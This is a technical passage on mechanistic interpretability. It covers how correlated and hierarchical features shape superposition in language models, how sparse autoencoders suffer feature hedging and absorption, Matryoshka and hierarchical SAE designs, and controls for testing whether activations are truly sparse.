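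This also helps explain why features that always occur together tend toward orthogonal directions, as Elhage and colleagues found. A network with enough dimensions can give correlated features separate directions and reconstruct each one accurately. When it has too few, it loses less information by sharing directions between correlated features than between unrelated ones.

Weight decay, a common training method that continually shrinks a network's weights, also favours shared directions. To filter out interference and still recover a feature, its direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is about equal to the number of features represented. For the projection, the sum is only

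$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(P)=m$$

With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, this is 1,000 instead of up to 10,000. The comparison is rough because the filtering solution might not represent every word and the two solutions can have different errors.

The trained networks followed this pattern. With 200 dimensions, two-dimensional maps of the word directions showed clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

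### The month circle and the Beatles

In the Wikipedia samples, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the month data under PCA. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with, so December raises the reconstruction of "Christmas". An article that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the contributions from all 12 months nearly cancel.

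A linear decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. This alone doesn't show that interference helped, because the decoder would also recover a month that had a dimension almost to itself. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a linear test with a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The 522 words could also have passed because each had a dimension almost to itself.

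Words associated with the Beatles provide better evidence. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it, but on real text its $R^2$ was above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contained the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. "Christmas" showed a similar benefit, although the network could partly reconstruct it alone. But the network reconstructs "Christmas" less well in an unusual context, because the words that normally support it are missing.

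Meaningful geometry also doesn't guarantee that a network represents each feature accurately. Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 formed sensible clusters. The network had placed them near related words without storing enough information to tell whether each was present.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the circle formed by representations of the months depends on much more than how the months co-occur with one another. They removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia and calculated 1,000-dimensional word embeddings from the rest. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the correct order.

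Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year $t$, that affects many words at once. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August. Suppose that each word $i$ has a preferred time $t_i$ and occurs with probability

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent once $t$ is fixed, averaging over the year gives

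$$P(i,j)=P(i)P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over the year. If $g$ is a cosine with height 0.8, for instance, two words from the same season occur together 32% more often than independent words, and two from opposite seasons 32% less often. With thousands of seasonal words, removing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the main pattern. Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

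A single topic, season or place can make a large group of words more likely at once, so dependence extends beyond a few obvious pairs that a toy model could handle as exceptions.

### Can words stand in for a model's features?

The bag-of-words experiment shows that superposition can benefit from realistic correlations, but those correlations are between words in long windows of text. A language model computes activations for one token at a time, and a token's activations need not represent every word in the surrounding 20 lines or paragraphs. Longer windows had more active words per sample but needed fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and their reconstructions were easier to reproduce with a linear decoder. Interference would therefore probably help less often with shorter windows.

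Words also differ from the features a model might use. A bag of words doesn't record word order or how strongly a feature is active, and it has only one entry for a word with several meanings. If the vocabulary ignores capitals, "May" the month and "may" the verb are the same feature. A language model can use context to distinguish them, and Karkada and colleagues found that its month representations become more circular through the layers when the prompt makes the meaning of "May" clear. A model may also have one feature for a topic, and then it doesn't need to represent the topic's correlated words separately on every token.

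*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* replicated the clusters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week also formed a circle. Such correlations could explain the calendar order of the separate weekday clusters in Llama 3.1 8B. A small transformer also showed clusters and a month circle, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the bag-of-words task than to predicting the next token.

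Work by Karkada and colleagues makes a connection with real language models more plausible. Their theory, derived for word embeddings, also predicted the shapes that months and historical years form in large language models. This is good evidence that co-occurrence shapes the geometry, but weaker evidence that interference helps these models in the same way, because related features could be close together for other reasons, such as being used in similar computations.

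### Feature hedging

Correlation also makes features harder to find. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE with too few latents can mix correlated features. Their simplest example has two features in perpendicular directions and only one latent. The first feature is active 25% of the time. We would like the latent to represent only this feature, but that often doesn't give the lowest reconstruction error.

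Suppose that the latent has value 1 when the first feature is active and 0 otherwise. The squared error is lowest when the latent adds this amount of the second feature's direction to the reconstruction:

$$P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid\text{not }f_1)$$

The SAE's bias supplies the rest of the average. For the probabilities that Chanin and colleagues used, this gives the following results.

| Relationship | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is not | Correlation | Amount of $f_2$ mixed in |
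|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | +0.1 |
| Negative | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs made errors with the same signs. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and the bias contained 0.2 of the second feature, as this calculation predicts. When they were positively correlated, the latent included some of the second feature unless the sparsity penalty was strong. The penalty helps because a latent that responds to the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone. It doesn't help when the correlation is negative, because subtracting the second feature never makes the latent fire more often.

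When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both features correctly despite their correlation. Hedging therefore requires both correlated features and too few latents. Both conditions are likely in language models. Even the dictionary with 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked many concepts that the model had learned.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, then continued training each one both with and without 64 added latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured this change, subtracted the result for random directions, and averaged over all the old latents.

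The score was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero even with 65,536. In one example that fits the theory well, an added latent responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most in the predicted direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets.

The score may decline with width partly because of how it is calculated. Adding 64 latents increases a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so a smaller share of the old latents in the larger dictionary is likely to be closely related to a new one. Random directions are also a weak control. Training changes decoder directions mostly along directions in which the activations vary, and new latents probably point along those directions too, so the widest SAEs could have a small positive score without hedging.

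An SAE with plenty of latents may still fail to recover features if they occur together too often. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a limit for its own SAE training method of about $1/\sqrt n$ on a measure of co-occurrence, where $n$ is the number of features. In a synthetic test with 256 features and 2,048 latents, the method clearly recovered the features only below that limit, which was 0.0625. The limit would be much stricter for a model with millions of features, although other training methods may have different limits.

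### Colours, shapes and their combinations

SAEs can also learn combinations of features even when they have enough latents to represent each feature separately. In a toy example, each input has one of two colours and one of two shapes, and all four combinations are equally common. The network stores the colours in opposite directions on a horizontal axis and the shapes in opposite directions on a vertical axis. An SAE with four latents could use one latent for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each of the four combinations, which lie along the diagonals.

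An L1 penalty is proportional to the total strength of the active latents. If an input's colour and shape always have the same strength $A$, representing them with two separate latents takes a total strength of $2A$, while a single diagonal latent for the combination takes only $1.41A$. SAEs trained on such data with an L1 penalty mostly learned combinations.

They also learned combinations when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The difference in average total strength is smaller here, 1 with separate latents and 0.94 with diagonal ones, and both reconstruct every input perfectly. An additional penalty on latents with similar directions didn't solve the problem.

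The SAE's solution isn't obviously wrong, however. Its input is only points in a plane, without the labels "colour" and "shape". When the strengths are equal, all the points lie on the diagonals, exactly as they would if the dataset had been built directly from four combination features. No method could therefore determine from these points that colour and shape were meant to be the basic features.

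The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The points then fill a square, and only the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent. A method based on independence could recover these original axes, but one based on sparsity selects the diagonals. Neither pair of directions gives a heavy-tailed distribution, but the diagonals come closer, with an excess kurtosis of −0.6 compared with −1.2 along the original axes.

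If some inputs have only a colour or only a shape, the original features can be identified in the data, because those inputs lie on the axes. When three quarters of the inputs were like this, SAEs found the separate features more often but still not reliably. This failure is harder to attribute to an arbitrary choice of labels, because such data do favour the original description.

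## What happens when one concept contains another?

Every dog is an animal, so a feature for dogs never occurs without the feature for animals. This violates independence more strictly than correlations between related words do, since those only make co-occurrence more likely. Researchers call the broad feature the parent and the narrow one the child.

Suppose that "animal" has a density of 5% and "dog" a density of 1%. If "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, both are active on 1% of tokens. That is 20 times the 0.05% expected if they were independent. Their correlation is 0.44, the highest possible for two features with these densities.

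The simplest form of superposition fails on a pair like "dog" and "animal". If a model stored the two features in opposite directions on one dimension, they would cancel whenever the input contained a dog. The expected error would be 0.02, twice the error from leaving out "dog" altogether. Elhage and colleagues tested features that always occur together and features that never do, but a hierarchy combines both patterns, since "dog" always occurs with "animal" and hardly ever with "cat".

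### How models arrange broad and narrow concepts

The best-known proposal comes from Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They define a concept's vector by what it does to the model's output. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the idea with birds and fish. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal the model expresses, but not the probability that it expresses an animal. A child's vector should therefore be its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it:

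$$\ell_{\text{dog}}=\ell_{\text{animal}}+r,\qquad r\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}}=0$$

The dog and animal vectors themselves are not orthogonal. Their cosine is 0.71 if the refinement is as long as the animal vector. Park and colleagues report that simple sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) with one corner for each alternative.

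They tested this on Gemma 2B with concepts from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones. The model's unembedding matrix has one vector per token, and they estimated each concept's vector $\ell$ from the tokens for that concept and the more specific concepts under it. For a true parent and child, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ should be close to zero.

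Critics soon objected that this result is easy to obtain, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* found the same orthogonality for joy and sadness, and for meaningless concepts made of random words. A follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that random concepts form simplices too. It also found the same geometry in untrained, random unembeddings once they were rescaled, as Park and colleagues do, to equalise the variance in all directions.

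Park replied by adding baselines, including one that pairs each child with a random parent. With random parents, the cosines were clearly different from zero, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the result.

This baseline doesn't fully answer the objection, because a true parent shares words with its child. Suppose each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors (a simplification of the actual method), the word vectors are random, and the parent has five times as many words as the child. The expected cosine is then about zero for a true parent and −0.41 for an unrelated one. Estimating each vector from a separate random 70% of its words, as Park and colleagues do, only lowers the true parent's cosine to −0.14. Nested word lists can therefore produce most of the contrast even when the word vectors are random. A better control, also introduced in Park's reply, shuffles the vectors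 among the words but keeps the lists.

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but propose a simpler cause. They found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, with the effect falling off roughly exponentially with distance. Word embeddings built from these co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve gives the split between plants and animals an eigenvalue of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the split between flowers and trees, so an embedding with few dimensions would keep the broader distinction.

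Gemma's unembeddings followed the same pattern across many parts of WordNet, much more closely than when the words were in random order. Embeddings built from the co-occurrence curve alone also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported. The geometry is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though the model may still use that geometry.

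All these tests concern the output vectors of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because his name takes several tokens. The paper extends the analysis to intermediate layers.

### Why an SAE can lose its "animal" latent

In the intermediate layers, researchers mostly use SAEs to look for hierarchies, but the sparsity penalty makes them harder to find. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "animal", a feature present on 5% of tokens, and one for "dog", present on 1%. If it codes both features faithfully, both latents fire on dogs, and together they contribute $0.05+0.01=0.06$ active latents per token on average.

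The SAE can do better by adding the animal direction to the dog latent's decoder vector. The dog latent then reconstructs the whole input by itself, and the animal latent can stay off.

| Input | Faithful coding | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| A dog (1% of tokens) | "animal" and "dog" fire | Only "dog" fires |
| Another animal (4%) | "animal" fires | "animal" fires |
| No animal (95%) | Neither fires | Neither fires |
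| Active latents per token | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so any penalty on the number of active latents favours the "animal" latent that misses dogs, an outcome called feature absorption. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears completely. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a latent for punctuation.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove the same point for an L1 penalty on total strength. If a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction moves into the child's latent, the penalty for the pair is proportional to

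$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{parent only}}$$

which is $0.06-0.01\,\delta$ in the example. The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer as it absorbs the parent. If all decoder vectors must have length 1, the dog latent has to fire at a strength of 1.41 instead, and full absorption lowers the penalty only to 0.054. It still pays.

Absorption distorts the measurements behind much of the evidence about sparsity. The "animal" latent has a density of 4% instead of 5%, and its density falls further with each kind of animal that gets its own latent. Absorption also lowers L0, especially when the hierarchy is deep. If a token about a corgi activates features for "animal", "mammal", "dog" and "corgi", a single corgi latent may represent all four. If the four directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the token causes as much interference as four features, but the corgi latent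 adds only one to L0.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption in a simulation with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so absorption is a different problem from feature hedging, which requires too few latents.

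"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in a real model, using the first letter of a word as the parent feature because its correct value is never in doubt. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". Each prompt gave Gemma 2 2B two examples of words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The paper trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word, using 80% of the words, and tested both the probes and the SAEs on the remaining 20%. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

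Most letters had one or two latents that closely matched the probe, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents that were nearly always right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, the latents missed fewer words but fired on more words that started with other letters.

One latent at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. It did not fire on "short", though a probe for S words classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction.

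Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while switching off any other latent had little effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the S direction from this latent and repeated the test, switching the latent off no longer mattered much, so the model had been relying on the S direction, which "short" shares with other S words.

They count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for its letter are inactive, and one other latent is clearly the most important for the answer and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It varied widely between letters, but was generally higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including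 some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

This rate is probably an underestimate. The metric excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a revised metric that covers all layers and partial absorption.

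### Do larger dictionaries bring the parent back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that absorption can grow and then shrink as an SAE gets wider. It can grow because a wider SAE has more specialised latents that can absorb a general one. To see how it can then shrink, suppose an SAE is learning a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, it learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it has room for a separate latent for each feature.

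They trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the main latent for the prefix "a" in Gemini's embedding model fired on texts with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

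The largest SAE also had a limit of 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

This conflicts somewhat with the first-letter results, since Chanin and colleagues doubted that adjusting width or sparsity could solve the problem. But the two studies measure different things. A latent can fire on nearly all the texts in a family and still miss particular words, and an embedding of a text differs from the residual stream at one token.

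A strict penalty can also have the opposite effect and eliminate the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a parent with $k$ children active at once, each adding a detail of strength $\alpha$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, while $k$ child latents cost $k\lambda$ and leave none. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

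With two active children and $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. There is no threshold when only one child is active, because a child latent adds no more to the sparsity penalty than the parent latent does and is more accurate. The penalty therefore tends to remove "animal" from tokens that refer to one animal, and to remove the specific animals from inputs that mention several.

Zhang tested a consequence of this formula on families of WordNet concepts, using SAEs for Pythia-160M. The gap between parent and child decoder vectors followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 in families held out from the analysis. This supports the formula only indirectly, because the test measured the SAEs' geometry and not the threshold.

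### Matryoshka SAEs and other hierarchical designs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tackle absorption by changing what the SAE has to reconstruct. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

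$$L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the "animal" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "dog" latent only to a larger one. If the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, the smallest dictionary misses the animal direction on 1% of tokens, which adds 0.01 to its error for a feature of strength 1. Absorption reduces the average number of active latents per token by 0.01, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty per active latent is above 1. With a penalty that high, encoding a feature of strength 1 would increase the loss if its latent belonged only to the largest dictionary. But if both latents first appear in the same dictionary, nothing in the loss prevents absorption.

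Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with six others at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating single concepts. For example, when a classifier had learned to associate professions with gender, removing the Matryoshka SAE's gender latents reduced that association more than removing those of other SAEs. On most measures, the Matryoshka SAE improved or held steady as it grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

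Matryoshka SAEs have modest drawbacks. Training took about 50% longer, and at a low L0, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions worsened its predictions slightly more. On a model trained to play chess, where researchers know the exact state of the board, the Matryoshka SAE was no better than the others at a low L0 and worse at a high one. The small inner dictionaries may also encourage feature hedging, which is strongest in narrow SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not ensure that the same useful latents reappear in each training run.

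Other designs build the hierarchy in more directly. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes dictionaries for image patches in which an element can be active only if its parent in a fixed tree is also active. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies a similar rule to SAEs. A small top-level SAE detects general concepts, and each of these has its own lower-level SAE, which runs only when the general concept is active, so a "corgi" latent could fire only when "dog" does. The rule assumes that each narrow concept has a single parent, but Bussmann and colleagues found that some latents were closely related to several broader ones.

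*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, the match-and-subtract procedure that Smith and Lewicki applied to sound. Its synthetic experiments build on the code Bussmann and colleagues wrote for their own synthetic experiments.

Any design that learns its own hierarchy also has to decide which latents are parent and child. The obvious rule is to call one latent the child of another if it fires only when the other does. Peng and colleagues used activation patterns to find 114,762 such pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from "food" through "potatoes" to "hash browns". But *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule often links unrelated concepts. Some of these links would be expected by chance. If a rare latent fires on only ten tokens, an unrelated latent that fires on half of all tokens has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on all ten.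 Among 100,000 such rare latents, it would appear to have about 100 children. Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction.

### A fault in the SAE or a fact about the model?

An SAE with absorption might be describing the model correctly. Perhaps the model represents a dog by one direction of its own and uses its "animal" direction only for animals without one. The activations alone may be unable to settle this. If $a$ and $d$ are the animal and dog directions, and $z_a$ and $z_d$ their strengths, then

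$$z_a\,a+z_d\,d=(z_a-z_d)\,a+z_d\,(a+d)$$

The left-hand side codes both features separately, and the right-hand side is absorption. When the strengths are always equal, the animal term on the right is zero for every dog. Both descriptions then fit perfectly, and interference with other features is the same because both give the same vector.

The descriptions are no longer equivalent when the strengths vary independently. If "dog" is sometimes stronger than "animal", $z_a-z_d$ is negative, which a latent can't represent. Peng and colleagues allow for this in their theory. This assumption rules out full absorption and helps them prove that a large enough SAE recovers the parent. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, varying the parent's strength led to partial absorption. When parent and child both had strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75,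 its latent didn't fire.

A better test is whether the model uses the shared direction when processing the narrow concept. One could train a probe for "animal" on cats, horses and other animals, excluding dogs, and then apply it to dogs. If the model stores dogs separately, the probe should hardly respond. If it does respond, one could remove its direction from the activations for dogs. A model that relies on the shared direction should then stop treating dogs as animals but still distinguish them from other things. Removing an unrelated direction of the same strength should not have this effect.

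The first-letter experiments come close to this test. The probes identified the letter in words they had not been trained on, which suggests that those words share a direction with others that start with the same letter. For "short", the ablations showed that the model used this direction to answer. The S latent's failure to activate was therefore a fault in the SAE. The main weakness is that other forms of the word, such as "Short", may have been among the probe's training words.

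The evidence is weaker for "animal" and "dog". Park and colleagues report geometry that also suggests a shared direction, but it comes from output vectors and may only reflect which words occur together. A model has to find a word's first letter to spell it, but it can often continue a sentence about a dog without using the fact that dogs are animals.

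## Does a sparse dictionary show that the activations are sparse?

Most of the evidence about language models so far comes from SAEs, which are trained to produce sparse codes on any data. A TopK SAE with $k=32$ has an L0 of 32 even on random noise, so a low L0 is not by itself evidence of sparse features. To get that evidence, we have to compare how accurately the sparse code reconstructs the activations with how accurately it would reconstruct data without sparse features. Olshausen and Field similarly compared the kurtosis of learned basis functions with that of random ones.

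Sparse codes can fit Gaussian noise well. Suppose we use Smith and Lewicki's match-and-subtract procedure to code each noise vector with 20 directions from a dictionary of 65,536 random ones. If the noise spreads evenly over 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the code explains about 14% of the variance. If the noise and the dictionary occupy only 100 dimensions, it explains about 97%. An ordinary SAE with 20 active latents explained 73% for Gemma 2 2B, but the variance of the model's activations isn't spread evenly, so we can't tell how much of the 73% depends on sparse features without a Gaussian control that has the same covariance.

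### What to compare with

Each control keeps some properties of the activations and removes others.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian data | The number of dimensions | Everything else |
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | The variance in every direction | Heavy tails, clusters and sparse features |
| Shuffled activations | The distribution of each coordinate | Dependence between coordinates |
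| Untrained network | The text and the architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Random dictionary | The activations | The learned directions |

Neuroscientists often shuffle their data. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for analysing networks of neurons, shifts each neuron's recording in time by a separate amount. This preserves each neuron's firing statistics but destroys its precise co-activation with other neurons. The equivalent for a language model would be to permute each activation coordinate separately across tokens. This would also remove the correlations between the raw coordinates, so it would be better to permute the coordinates along the principal components, which are already uncorrelated.

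The case for testing untrained networks comes from a brain-imaging study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers risk similar mistakes unless they run the same analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for. Its suggestions include networks with random weights, networks with only some layers randomised, and random rotations of the activations. Rotations can't test sparsity, however, because rotating the dictionary in the same way gives exactly the same code and error.

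### The first direct test

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a number that would approximate the count of active features without depending on tiny coefficients. They learned a dictionary by sparse coding with an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$. Let $A$ be the average sum of the coefficients on one input, $M$ the average size of the largest coefficient, and $E$ the average squared reconstruction error. Their two preferred measures are then

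$$S_1=\frac{A}{M},\qquad L_{\text{norm}}=\frac{E+\lambda A}{\lambda M}=S_1+\frac{E}{\lambda M}$$

The average coefficient norm, $S_1$, counts each feature in proportion to its strength. If every input has coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, $S_1$ is 1.6, while L0 is 3. The normalised loss, $L_{\text{norm}}$, adds a penalty for reconstruction error. They found that $\lambda$ worked best at about a tenth of $M$, where an error of $0.1M^2$ adds as much to the loss as one extra feature at full strength.

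To test the measures, they generated data much like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,024 independent, equally rare features in 256 dimensions and active values between 0 and 1. Both measures tracked the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. Active features have an average value of one half, so a reading of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features. A reading near the plateau could come from 50 active features or from several hundred.

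They also tried three datasets without sparse features. One was a standard Gaussian, and another had random signs in every coordinate. The third had Gaussian directions but heavy-tailed lengths, which resembles the shared contrast that made image filters look sparse. Both measures separated all three from the sparse data. The number of nonzero coefficients (L0) did not reliably distinguish the heavy-tailed set from the sparse data, so variation in length can look like sparsity when L0 is the only measure.

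Deng and colleagues then applied the measures to the token embeddings of small BERT and TinyStories models, GPT-Neo and GPT-2. For every model, the normalised loss was far below that of a standard Gaussian and within the range where the measure had been accurate. The sparse codes explained over 90% of the variance, and the directions were often interpretable. For example, the embedding of "season" split into parts for television shows, times of year and lengths of time. The measures also indicated that later layers of the BERT models were sparse.

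This is suggestive evidence, but the Gaussian reference did not match the embeddings' covariance. Embeddings that concentrate their variance in fewer directions would get a lower normalised loss even if they were Gaussian. Each vocabulary entry also has just one token embedding, however often it occurs. Token embeddings can show that a word combines a few meanings, but not how many features are active on a token in running text.

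### When sparse data look Gaussian

Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may fail if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. This follows from the central limit theorem, since the activation along any direction is a sum of small contributions from many features. The rarer a feature is, the less it contributes to the variance along its own direction.

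Suppose that an average of 20 features of strength 1 are active in 256 dimensions, and that all features have random directions and equal densities. The table shows the excess kurtosis of the readings, which is zero for Gaussian data.

| Features | Density of each | Along a feature's direction | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.0% | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| 8,192 | 0.24% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
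| 65,536 | 0.031% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0019% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every row has the same number of active features, but with a million features, a feature's direction looks like any other direction. The measures still worked with 2,048 features in 256 dimensions, the largest number tested. A language model may have a much higher ratio of features to dimensions, so its activations could be sparse even if they were no easier to code than Gaussian data.

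### A Gaussian with the right covariance

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison, although for image models and as a control for a different question. Li trained SAEs on one layer each of SigLIP and DINOv2, which turn every patch of an image into a vector, and trained others on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. All the SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, which let the number of active latents vary.

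| | Active latents, real data | Active latents, Gaussian | Variance unexplained, real data | Variance unexplained, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 6,144 latents | 223 | 819 | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| DINOv2, 3,072 latents | 76 | 376 | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The real activations needed about a quarter as many latents in SigLIP and a fifth as many in DINOv2, and the SAEs also reconstructed them more accurately. So covariance alone can't explain the sparse codes in these two layers. This is the strongest evidence here that the activations themselves have structure suited to a sparse code.

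That structure may not be sparse features, because Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations can still differ from them in length. If some patches have much longer vectors than others, the SAE can use few latents on the short ones without adding much error. This would lower the average L0 even if no direction is special. Rescaling each Gaussian vector to the length of a real one would test this explanation.

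Language models have a more extreme version of the problem. Massive activations occur on very few tokens but can give one direction a huge variance. A Gaussian with the same covariance would have large values along that direction on nearly every token, so it would need more active latents for this reason alone. Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of accuracy. If one direction carries 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly and explains half of the remaining variance scores 95%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also measures the error without the first principal component.

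### Sparse codes for untrained transformers

A Gaussian control can't show whether the model learned the sparse structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used 100 million tokens of text to train TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

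| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the learned embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector at each occurrence | Learned |

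To score interpretability, they had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE, tested the explanations on marked tokens in other text, and calculated the AUC. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The randomised versions were also generally much closer to the trained model than to the noise control in explained variance and in the similarity between activations and reconstructions. The interpretability gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

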